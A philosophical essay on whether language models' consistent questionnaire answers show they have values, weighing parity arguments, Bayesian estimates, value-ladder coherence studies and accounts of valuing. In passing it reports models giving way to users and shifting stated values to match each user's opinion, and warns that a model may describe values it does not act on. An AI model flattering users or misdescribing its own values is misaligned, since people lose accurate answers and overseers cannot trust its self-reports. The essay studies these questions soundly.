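More importantly for the question of values, the researchers usually told the model what to aim for. Someone who follows the instruction "test anyone with a risk above 20%" shows what they believe about the patient's risk, but not how much they care about the patient's health. A similar study of values would infer from some of a model's decisions how much weight it gives to honesty, then use that weight to predict its decisions in other kinds of situation.

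Such a study wouldn't depend on how well models describe themselves. A model can behave consistently and still describe itself wrongly. This may be true of the models in Contreras's study, since people could see stable differences in guardedness that the models' own answers missed. By contrast, the models that gave way to users after one set of questions but not in a fresh conversation behaved inconsistently. Either kind of model could still answer a questionnaire the same way every time.

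## Whether human-level consistency is evidence that a model has values

Suppose a model's answers to a values questionnaire are as consistent as a typical person's. An argument from parity says that we should then treat the two alike:

1. People have values, although their answers and conduct are only moderately consistent.
2. Some language models are at least as consistent as people.
3. Whatever support consistency gives to the claim that a person has values, it gives equally to the claim that a model has them.
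4. So we have the same reason to attribute values to those models as to people.

Hardly anyone would reject the first premise, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. "The same reason" refers only to the support that consistency provides, which may be small. Few people attribute values to a friend because the friend's questionnaire scores stayed stable over two weeks.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) makes a similar argument about consciousness. It argues that if a system performed identically to a conscious being on every empirical measure, it would be inconsistent to credit only one of them with consciousness on the basis of that performance. Even then, it allows for other explanations, such as a very sophisticated simulation without consciousness. The evidence for values is much weaker, since the models match people on a few measures and differ from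 them on many others.

### Consistent across which changes?

The second premise, that models are as consistent as people, is true by some measures but not others. Large models are probably at least as consistent as people when a questionnaire is repeated or reworded. But several older models' priorities changed order more between unrelated conversations than young people's did over years, and models' descriptions of themselves often don't match their behaviour.

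The argument that models have values because they are as consistent as people therefore has to be made separately for each kind of change, and models do best on the kinds that provide the least evidence of values. A man who tells the truth to his boss, his wife and the tax office gives better evidence that he values honesty than one who says every week that honesty matters to him.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the stability of models' answers that models have values. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They define a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" behind its judgments in different contexts. By this definition, a model with stable preferences has values, so the experiment can't show whether it is right to infer values from stable preferences.

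They also found that the answers of 11 of 21 representative models varied less than those of people in even the most uniform country. But the answers of one person asked repeatedly would probably also vary less than those of a whole country.

### What else we know about people

The third premise fails if we believe people have values mainly for other reasons and use consistency only as a check. We assume that a stranger cares about some things before she has answered any questions. Each of us knows that we have values ourselves, and other people have brains, needs and upbringings similar to ours.

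We also consider how much trouble people take when we judge what they value. *Most people do not “value the struggle”* (McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Bigman and Tamir about a man on a bus who picks up a wallet that a woman has dropped. In one version he hands it to her as she is about to get off, and in the other she has already left and he has to get off and run after her. Participants judged the man who ran to be more moral, because they inferred that doing the right thing mattered more to him. *When It's Not Easy to Do the Right Thing* (Zhao and Kushnir), a study of 192 children, found that even young children take costs into account, and that they see the virtue of a costly good deed before they see the virtue of overcoming a selfish desire.

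Regret can also be evidence of values. When a father shouts at his son and then apologises, the apology shows that he holds a value the shouting alone would have hidden.

Questionnaires reveal little about what someone would give up for a value, because ticking "very much like me" beside a portrait of a helpful person requires no sacrifice. Researchers have plenty of other evidence about people's values, but such answers may be most of the evidence they have about a model's. They could try to test what a model would give up by making it choose between acting on a value and getting something it has reliably chosen in other tests. It would still be unclear whether giving that thing up is a loss to the model in the way that missing a bus is to a person.

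### How much a steady score should count

Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence from a steady score can be. Suppose that someone sees a 20% chance that a model has values. The only alternative they consider is that it has learned a fixed description of itself, which determines how it answers questions about itself but has little effect on anything else it does. They think that a model with values would get a steady score with a probability of 0.9, and a model with only the description would get one with a probability of 0.6. After a steady score:

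chance that it has values = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%

The estimate rises by only seven points because the fixed description would usually have produced a steady score too. If the researcher repeated the test at temperature 0, both probabilities would be close to 1 and the estimate would hardly change.

The same score would count for much more on a test that a fixed description would seldom pass:

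| Test | Pass rate with values | Pass rate with only a description | Chance of values after a pass | Chance of values after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Harder test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 3% |
| Harder test that people often fail | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% | 12% |

People are the only respondents we are confident have values, so the human baseline is the best available guide to how often a respondent with values would pass. But it doesn't show how often a model without values would pass, and that rate accounts for most of the difference between 27% and 69%.

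Researchers could use a control to estimate how well a model would score on consistency tests if it lacked the values it claims. They could train a small model to describe itself as cautious, check that it behaves no more cautiously than before, and then give it the usual tests. If it did as well as other models, a good score would be almost no evidence that a model has values.

Running the same test again doesn't solve the problem, because the later scores add very little evidence. Ten steady scores would raise the estimate from 20% to 94% if each independently multiplied the odds by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), but a description that stays fixed on the first repetition will probably stay fixed on the next nine.

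The calculation also shows how the third premise could be true without making us equally confident that people and models have values. If someone is already 99% sure that a person has values, a steady score with the same two probabilities raises that to 99.3%. The score is equally strong evidence in both cases, but they were much more confident about the person to begin with.

People can disagree about how low the starting point for models should be. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro asks readers to imagine that a current language model had arrived on an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal workings but no known history. He expects many people would then be more willing to call it intelligent. He accepts that knowing how a system was built is evidence, but questions how much it should count once there is plenty of other evidence. In the example above,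 someone who started at 50% would end at 60%.

### Why a learned description is a serious rival

Anthropic has written a long description of the character and values it hopes Claude will have, and uses it in training. A Claude model would give consistent answers about its values whether it had come to act on that description, as Anthropic wants, or had only learned to describe itself that way. Anthropic also warns in the document that models may end up with flawed values without being aware of it, so even the developer doesn't treat what a model says about itself as conclusive.

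Pretraining creates a similar difficulty. In a passage published by YFile (2023), York University's news site, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe the "gaming problem". A system trained on a vast amount of human writing can reproduce the behaviour that persuades people it is sentient, even if nobody intends to deceive them. They argue that the behaviour then stops being evidence of sentience.

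This conclusion would be too strong for values. Imitation weakens the evidence from a human-like answer because it makes that answer more likely from a model without values. But the answer is worthless as evidence only if imitation would produce it as often as values would. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to a later work by Birch, similarly suggests that the gaming problem might be solved in a way that keeps behavioural evidence of consciousness useful.

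### Making the reason for a choice stronger

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses a test that is harder for a model to pass by relying on a fixed self-description. The paper responds to Mazeika and colleagues, who asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a score to each outcome so that the higher-scoring one was usually the one the model had chosen. They concluded that larger models have more coherent values. Ajayi and colleagues object that researchers can fit such scores to a fixed set of choices without learning whether the pattern extends to new cases.

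They therefore wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best. A recession, for example, could range from very deep to very mild. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes. If a model chooses a moderate recession over some other bad outcome, it should also choose a mild recession over that outcome.

In 59.5% of the comparisons, on average across 16 model set-ups, the better versions of an outcome never did worse than the poorer ones. The figures ranged from 10.1% for a base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so they could tell which was better, but their other choices weren't always consistent with that.

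Ajayi and colleagues say that a coherent model would score close to 100%, and that until models do, claims about their values deserve some scepticism. But they report no human results, and their measure is very strict. Each comparison contains six steps from one version to the next, and it fails if even one step goes in the wrong direction. If the steps were independent, a model that got 92% of them right would score about 60% (0.917⁶ ≈ 0.595). People might well make a few such mistakes in a long series of choices.

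A model that ignores the differences between versions also gets a perfect score on this measure. For example, if a model always chose the other outcome, however mild the recession became, its choices would never move in the wrong direction. This may have raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed unusually little from the worst version to the best. With reasoning, only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically significant trend, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which scored just 25.3% on the strict measure.

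Passing this test would be better evidence than a steady questionnaire score, because a general statement such as "I care about human well-being" doesn't determine how a mild recession compares with 30 other things. A model that passed might still have learned to predict what a sensible person would choose.

### Do we demand too much of models?

Defenders of the parity argument can reply that people also learn their values from others, so if this makes a model's values fake, it should make people's values fake too. Parents, schools and religions teach children what to care about, and many children say that sharing is good long before they share willingly.

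Gilestro puts the same challenge to people who deny that models are intelligent. He asks whether they would apply their standard to humans, and why training data should disqualify a model when education doesn't disqualify a person. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) give a similar answer to the claim that models can't represent the world because they only learn patterns. They argue that human thinking also depends heavily on learned patterns.

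These replies work against the idea that learned values can't be real, but they don't remove the worry about a fixed self-description, because that worry is about what a model has learned. Suppose one child has learned to say that honesty matters, and another has learned to admit it when she breaks a vase. Both learned from their parents, but we have much better evidence that the second child values honesty.

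We also ask adults for more evidence when they have had a chance to prepare their answers. If a job applicant says in two interviews that he is reliable, the employer will still want to call his former boss. She holds him to the same standard as her friends, because in both cases she considers how likely the person would be to say this if it weren't true. Researchers can give the same reason for wanting more than consistent answers from a model.

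*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair to dismiss people's grammatical errors as slips while treating models' errors as a lack of ability. It uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for comparing animals or machines with an inflated picture of human ability. Expecting near-perfect coherence from models without testing people for it could be an example. Another could be dismissing a model's moral views because they depend on the order of the questions, since professional philosophers' views do too.

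Gilestro gives the example of early chatbots that miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", at least partly because models process text in chunks of several letters. Critics saw the error as proof that the models understood nothing, but people can't instantly multiply 347 by 892, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand numbers.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against attributing human qualities to models, or applying human standards to them, without justification. Inferring values from a human-level retest score may be an example of the first mistake. But anyone who insists that a model must feel regret before it can have values needs to explain why, or they risk applying a human standard without justification.

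Gilestro's proposal for sceptics would work here too. They should name a test that someone could run, accept that it would count equally for a human or an animal, and commit to it before seeing the results. For instance, a sceptic who doubts that models have values might agree in advance to be persuaded if the weight a model gives to honesty in one set of tasks predicted its choices in very different tasks as well as the same measure predicts people's choices.

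### People who waver

The converse argument is that a model without human-level consistency has no values. Moore and colleagues accept part of this. They assume that consistency is necessary for having a value, though not sufficient, but they don't say how much is necessary. If the threshold were the median person's consistency, half of all people would have no values. If it were low enough for nearly everyone to meet, most of the large models that researchers have compared with people on reworded questions would meet it too.

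People don't usually treat wavering as a lack of values either. McManus and colleagues asked participants to compare two women who each find a wallet full of cash. Gabriella badly wants to keep the money but decides to return it, while Katy returns it without being tempted. Most participants thought Gabriella was less virtuous, and 72% to 78% made this kind of judgment across the first sets of studies. The result held even for scenarios based on cases where other participants had suggested that overcoming temptation would seem more virtuous.

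Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom had found the opposite among adults in *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016). In one of their stories, two children keep a promise to tidy up their toys, and adults preferred the child who had been tempted to go out and play. McManus and colleagues point out that the other child didn't like playing outside with her friends at all, which may have made her seem odd or cold. *Temptation and Virtue* (2025) likewise says the evidence depends on the situation, and notes that philosophers have long disagreed about whether the best people find it easy to be good.

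Participants in these studies compared how good the characters were, and didn't say whether the characters had values. But the stories make little sense unless the tempted characters have values, because Gabriella would have no reason to hesitate if she cared only about money.

Her conduct was also consistent in the end, since she returned the wallet. People who sometimes give in to temptation resemble an inconsistent model more closely. A man who is trying to drink less for his family's sake may fail every other weekend. If he hides the car keys before he starts and is ashamed the next day, his friends will probably think he means well and has a problem with alcohol. A swindler may be just as inconsistent about honesty, telling the truth to people who could check and lying to those who couldn't. We judge him ill-intentioned because his inconsistency always serves his interest in money.

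In these cases, observers give more weight to what the inconsistency depends on and what the person does about it than to how often the person is inconsistent.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider unstable output potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. One of their two replies is that each conversation creates a separate agent. An agent playing chess in one conversation wants to win and has no interest in the poetry discussed in another. If so, asking every question in a fresh prompt is like asking many siblings one question each, and differences between the answers don't show that any one sibling is inconsistent. But the agent's values would then last for only one conversation, a very short time compared with a person's.

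Their other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the different answers. Researchers can test this, because the answers should then follow what each user seems to want. Such a goal could explain why a model praises tradition to one user and novelty to another, but it couldn't easily explain why a model picks whichever option comes second, since few users care about the order.

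### Which inconsistencies count against values

An inconsistency is evidence against a value to the extent that it would be more likely in a model without that value. By this standard, some common patterns count for much more than others:

| What changes or fails to change | Does it count against the value? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The answer follows an option's position or label | Only a little | The answer tells us almost nothing, but the model may show a steady position in ratings or free text |
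| The answer flips when the reasons are nearly balanced | Hardly | People with firm values also waver over close calls |
| The choice changes with a morally relevant detail | No | Someone who cares about suffering should respond to how much of it there is |
| Priorities change after an unrelated joke | Yes, if people's change less | Human priorities can also shift after a short conversation |
| Conduct differs between settings in the same way each time | Usually not | The model may be weighing the same values differently in each setting |
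| The stated value follows each user's opinion | Yes, strongly | Agreeing with the user seems to matter more |
| The stated value makes no difference to conduct in any setting | Yes, strongly | The model acts as it would without the value |

A change can also be evidence against one value and for another. The swindler's lies are evidence that he values money and doesn't value honesty much.

Researchers could learn more by telling a model that it has just broken a rule it endorsed earlier in the conversation, then checking whether it corrects itself and follows the rule in later tasks. An apology alone would be weak evidence, because models often give in to users who are wrong. Some of the accusations should therefore be false, and a model that cares about the rule should reject those and accept the true ones. People would need to take the same test, and the choice-blindness experiment suggests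 they might not do very well.

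## Whether having values consists in being consistent

Inconsistency can be evidence that someone lacks a value without being the lack itself, just as a fever is evidence of an infection without being the infection. Philosophers disagree about what having a value is, and consistency matters much more on some of their accounts than on others. Three cases show the differences.

- **The lookup machine.** In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have written out every sensible conversation of a certain length. It finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and gives the next line. Suppose the programmers made all its lines honest.
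- **The actor.** A man plays an honest character, on stage and off, and never leaves the role. He does it for the money and would stop if the money did, but it never does.
- **Ruth.** Ruth thinks honesty matters a great deal. She still tells her mother she is busy when she isn't, and tells colleagues that late work is nearly done. She feels bad about it every time.

The machine and the actor are perfectly consistent and Ruth is not, yet most accounts treat her as the best candidate for someone who values honesty:

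| Having a value is... | Lookup machine | Actor | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a typical pattern of acting, thinking and feeling | At most partly | Partly | Partly |
| Wanting to want something | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Behaving in ways the value explains well | Yes | No, given what he would do unpaid | Yes, if her lies are predictable |
| Having an inner state that represents something as valuable | No | No | Yes |
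| Judging something good, having feelings about it and seeing reasons in it | No | No | Yes |

### A way of living

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, holds that to have an attitude is "at root, to live a certain way". A woman who values her marriage will say so if asked, work through tensions without resentment, be willing to compromise her career, and feel alarmed if her husband seems to grow distant. She doesn't have to do all of this, but she must fit the typical pattern well enough. Lapses don't count against her if something abnormal, such as a foul mood, excuses them.

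On this view, having a value requires some consistency, because a value is a lasting pattern. The pattern covers everything the value normally affects, and what people say about themselves is only a small part of it. Consistent behaviour isn't enough, because private thoughts and feelings count equally, so the actor who tells the truth but wouldn't mind lying doesn't value honesty.

For Schwitzgebel, what someone is made of doesn't affect whether they have values. He imagines aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, take pleasure in the deal and plan the next one. He thinks they value molybdenum over gold, even if they turn out to be made entirely of balsa wood. So the lookup machine's strange construction wouldn't rule out its having values, but if it had no feelings, it would have only part of the pattern. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing*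 that on Schwitzgebel's view, an AI system without conscious experience could still be a borderline case of a believer.

Ruth is a borderline case too. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely say one thing but are disposed to act as if they believed another. He argues that it isn't quite right to say either that they have the belief they profess or that they lack it. He has little sympathy for the excuse that they meant well but were weak, because crediting people with whatever they profess lets them think too well of themselves.

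To test a model on this account, researchers could list perhaps thirty things that people who value honesty typically do, such as correcting their own mistakes unprompted, refusing to write fake reviews and passing on bad news. They would then record which of these the model does and when it fails to do them. The resulting profile might be the full answer to whether the model "really" values honesty.

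### Wanting to want something

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) uses dispositions to explain what makes something a value, which is roughly that we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Despite its title, the paper doesn't defend the same view, because Lewis takes valuing itself to be "desiring to desire". An addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't desires it without valuing it.

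Consistent conduct is neither necessary nor sufficient for having values. Ruth wants to care more about telling the truth than about avoiding an awkward phone call, even on days when avoiding the call matters more to her. The actor behaves consistently but has no such wish.

A matching test would look at how a model would change itself. Researchers could let it choose training examples for its successor and see whether it picks frank answers over flattering ones without being told to. A model that often flatters users but picks the frank examples would resemble Ruth. But it might only be picking what a sensible developer would pick, and its choices alone couldn't rule that out.

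### The best explanation of behaviour

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make rational sense for someone who has them. In a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, Davidson says that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs.

The explanation has to be a good one, which for Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, means roughly that it is simple and makes accurate predictions across many circumstances, including ones that never arise. Saying that a woman wants coffee is a good explanation of what she does because it is far simpler than describing her cells and predicts quite well what she will do if the café is closed. An apple's fall is better explained by gravity than by a desire to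 fall, which is no simpler and predicts less.

Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" helps to show how much consistency this requires. He argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item, even if the pattern has exceptions. Take 1,000 choices between an honest and a dishonest option. Listing them takes 1,000 bits (yes/no digits). If a model chooses honestly with probability p, the shortest code takes on average about:

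bits needed = 1,000 × (−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p))

| Honest choices | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | Almost none |
| 90% | 469 |
| 80% | 722 |
| 60% | 971 |
| 50% | 1,000 |

So a pattern can be real even if one choice in five breaks it, and there is no natural cut-off at which it stops being real. But it also has to describe the choices better than other patterns do. Suppose the honest option came second in 80% of the questions, and the model always picked the second option. "Picks the second option" would then describe all 1,000 choices, and honesty would explain none of them.

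On this view, having values requires some consistency, but even perfect consistency isn't enough. The actor's love of money explains everything he does and what he would do if the money stopped. If Ruth's lies are predictable, they are only weak evidence against her valuing honesty, because "values honesty but hates awkwardness" may describe her very well.

The lookup machine is a harder case for interpretationists. "It values honesty" is much shorter than the machine's table of replies and predicts its conduct well, so on their view the machine seems to value honesty. But Block thought the machine had no intelligence, because its programmers had done all the thinking. Interpretationists can accept the odd result that the machine has the value, or they can add a condition about how the replies are produced.

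Nobody could build the machine, because even if a user could say only ten things at each of 50 turns, it would need to store 10⁵⁰ conversations, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth. A language model has far too few weights to converse that way. But a lookup table for a 40-item questionnaire needs only 40 entries, and it would give the same answers on every retest.

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to models that invent names. When asked for a story that gave a historical figure a new name, one model called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". Assuming that the model intended the name to refer to him helps predict how it would answer further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. That seems right, but having an intention about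 a name in one story is very different from having a value.

Goldstein and Levinstein look for richer plans in economic games. In one study they cite, GPT-4, now several generations old, asked for a smaller share of the money if it had earlier been the player proposing the split. They consider such behaviour suggestive but not decisive evidence of richer plans, and want to know whether models keep the same strategies when the prompt changes.

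### Alligators and happiness

The value ladders of Ajayi and colleagues are closer to what an interpretationist would want, because they test whether a model's choices fit together. One ladder runs from ten minutes of "a faint flicker of contentment" to ten minutes of the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. The researchers compared every rung with saving one alligator from death.

GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese model, was more likely to choose a human over the alligator when the human was mildly happy than when the human was happy. It was also less likely to choose the most intense happiness than the level below it. Ajayi and colleagues describe the incoherence they are testing for as a cycle in which the model prefers happiness to mild happiness, mild happiness to the alligator, and the alligator to happiness.

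However, their main measure also counts failures other than cycles. A model fails if it chooses one rung over the alligator 95% of the time and the next rung 90% of the time, even though it prefers both to the alligator. The wording may also affect the results, because in this ladder the middle rung is the short original sentence "A human is happy for ten minutes", while its neighbours are longer and more detailed.

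A second analysis used a less strict test. The researchers fitted a formula to 80% of each model's comparisons and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula assigned the first a higher probability of that choice 91.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the rungs, this fell to 66.4%. So the models' choices follow the ladders, despite frequent reversals. An interpretationist could call this a real pattern with noise. Ajayi and colleagues set a higher standard because they ask whether people could trust a model in new situations.

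They also doubt that coherence comes from size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1% and the full GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%. With reasoning, Mini still scored higher, at 74.3% against 58.6%. Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models tested with and without it, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Scores varied widely by topic. With reasoning, models averaged 89% on outcomes about life and species, 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise alone would have spread the failures evenly across topics, and suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training texts. But noise reverses weak preferences more easily than strong ones, so it could produce the same contrast if models' preferences about religious outcomes are weaker. Either way, it would be safer to attribute values to these models topic by topic than all at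 once.

### Something inside that causes the behaviour

Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, contrast views like Schwitzgebel's with the view that to value something is to be in an inner state that represents it as valuable. On the second view, this state normally helps to cause the behaviour associated with the value, but the behaviour isn't part of the value.

Their example is Barak, a devoted partner who becomes severely depressed. He stops making an effort and hardly reacts to his partner's good or bad news, but still sincerely says that he values the relationship. If valuing is a pattern of living, he no longer values it. If valuing is an inner state, he may still value it, because the state may persist while the depression blocks its usual effects. On this second view, consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a value, and is only evidence of it.

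The actor shows why this account is hard to test. He has an inner representation of honesty that guides everything he says, but he represents honesty as what the role requires. Michael Smith draws a similar distinction in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). Someone can recognise a rule of etiquette, such as the rule that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person, without embracing it. Any model that can discuss honesty sensibly must recognise it in some way, so finding a representation of honesty inside a model wouldn't show that the model values it.

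Researchers would have to change the representation and observe the effect. Goldstein and Levinstein describe such a test on a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. This didn't show that the model used the information, so researchers altered the activity to see whether the model's moves changed to match.

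Researchers could look for activity in the model that tracks whether an option is honest, and suppress that activity. If the model then lied more in reference letters, bug reports and medical advice, but could still tell which statements were lies, the researchers would have found something closer to embracing honesty than to recognising it.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect this kind of question to be easier to settle than the interpretationist one, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. But they add that consistency matters here too, because a state that guides behaviour under some prompts and not others may not play a steady enough role to count as a belief or desire.

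Jahn and Beck think the choice between the views depends partly on what we want the concept for, and they don't say which view is right. Someone deciding whether to let a model handle their accounts mainly needs to know what it will do. An engineer who wants to know whether it will stay honest in untested conditions has more reason to care about what causes its behavior.

### Judgment, feeling and reasons

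Other philosophers ask for more than a single state. For Gary Watson, writing in 1975, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would set out, in a calm moment and without fooling themselves, as making for a good life. Samuel Scheffler's account, as Jahn and Beck report it, has at least four elements:

1. believing that the thing is good or worthwhile
2. being open to various emotions about it
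3. experiencing those emotions as appropriate
4. treating it as a source of reasons when deciding what to do.

Ruth probably meets all four. She regrets her lies, thinks she ought to regret them, and hesitates before telling them. The actor meets none, despite his spotless record. Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that people who are tired, ill or in despair can see all the good they could do and lack the will to do it. So on these accounts, having a value doesn't require consistent conduct, though it does require some consistency of concern. If Ruth regretted only the lies that people found out about, we would suspect that she cared about her reputation rather than honesty.

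Whether a model could meet Scheffler's conditions depends partly on whether it can have emotions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that desires don't require conscious feelings, since a person could act from duty without pleasure, and we could know that aliens had desires before knowing whether they were conscious. That may be true of desire, but Scheffler holds that valuing requires emotion. His fourth condition, which concerns reasons for action, is easier to test. Researchers could check whether a model brings up honesty as a reason when the prompt doesn't mention it, and whether it gives honesty more weight when a lie would do more harm.

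In a 1999 paper on people with Alzheimer's disease, Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many patients can still value things after losing much of their memory, because valuing doesn't require a grasp of one's life as a whole. On her account, roughly, a person values something if they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. This suggests another test, in which researchers try to talk a model out of both honesty and a trivial preference, such as one for short paragraphs. A model that values honesty should give up the trivial preference much more readily.

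### If people have no broad traits either

In his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, John Doris used experiments like those on cheating schoolchildren to argue that people don't have broad character traits such as honesty or compassion. He thought they have at most narrow ones, such as honesty in exams. If he is right, matching people's consistency across situations might show only that a model has narrow tendencies too.

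This would weaken the human side of the parity argument, but how much depends on the account of valuing. If a value is a pattern of conduct and feeling, few people would fully value honesty. Schwitzgebel could accept that, since he suspects that we are usually in between. On Lewis's or Watson's account, Doris's evidence has little bearing on people's values, because a child who cheats in one room and not in another may want to be honest in both.

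The second defense of human values says that they lie in what people want or judge, and so survive inconsistent conduct. Anyone who accepts this can't use inconsistent conduct alone to show that a model has no values. They would have to argue that the model lacks the wants or judgments.

### Weights, character or conversation

Researchers testing for consistency also need to specify whether they are measuring the model's weights or a character the weights produce. The same weights can produce a truthful assistant and, on request, a lying villain. The two would be inconsistent if the values belonged to the weights as a whole, but people don't judge a human actor's honesty by the roles he plays.

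Ajayi and colleagues take their ladder results as evidence that values belong to a character. The base version of GLM-4.5 avoided reversals in only 10.1% of sequences, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. They consider this difference strong support for the view that post-training selects from a base model's many personas.

Much of the gap may come from the scoring. The researchers calculated the base model's preferences from its probabilities, so even a tiny dip probably counted as a reversal. The other models gave definite answers at temperature 0, which makes ties between rungs common, and ties don't count as reversals. The base model scored slightly higher than the post-trained one (0.964 against 0.957) on a measure of how closely each sequence fits a steadily rising or falling curve, where 1 is a perfect fit.

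Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent. If so, researchers should look for consistency within one long conversation. The patients Jaworska discusses give us a reason not to dismiss such an agent's values just because it will remember nothing tomorrow.

Some AI agents keep their goals in a file outside the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe one such agent in a simulated town. Its written description included planning a Valentine's Day party, and it met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Someone could remove such an agent's goal by deleting a sentence from the file, without changing the model's weights.

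Role-play could help show whether a model keeps a value while playing a character who lacks it. An actor who plays a liar will still tell the audience if the theatre is on fire. Researchers could have a model play a con man and then have the user mention, apparently in earnest, that they have just mixed two cleaning products and feel dizzy. If the model breaks character and tells the user the truth about the danger, its concern for honesty or for the user's safety comes from outside the con man role. If it stays in character and says the fumes are harmless, any such concern it shows as an assistant may be just another part it plays.
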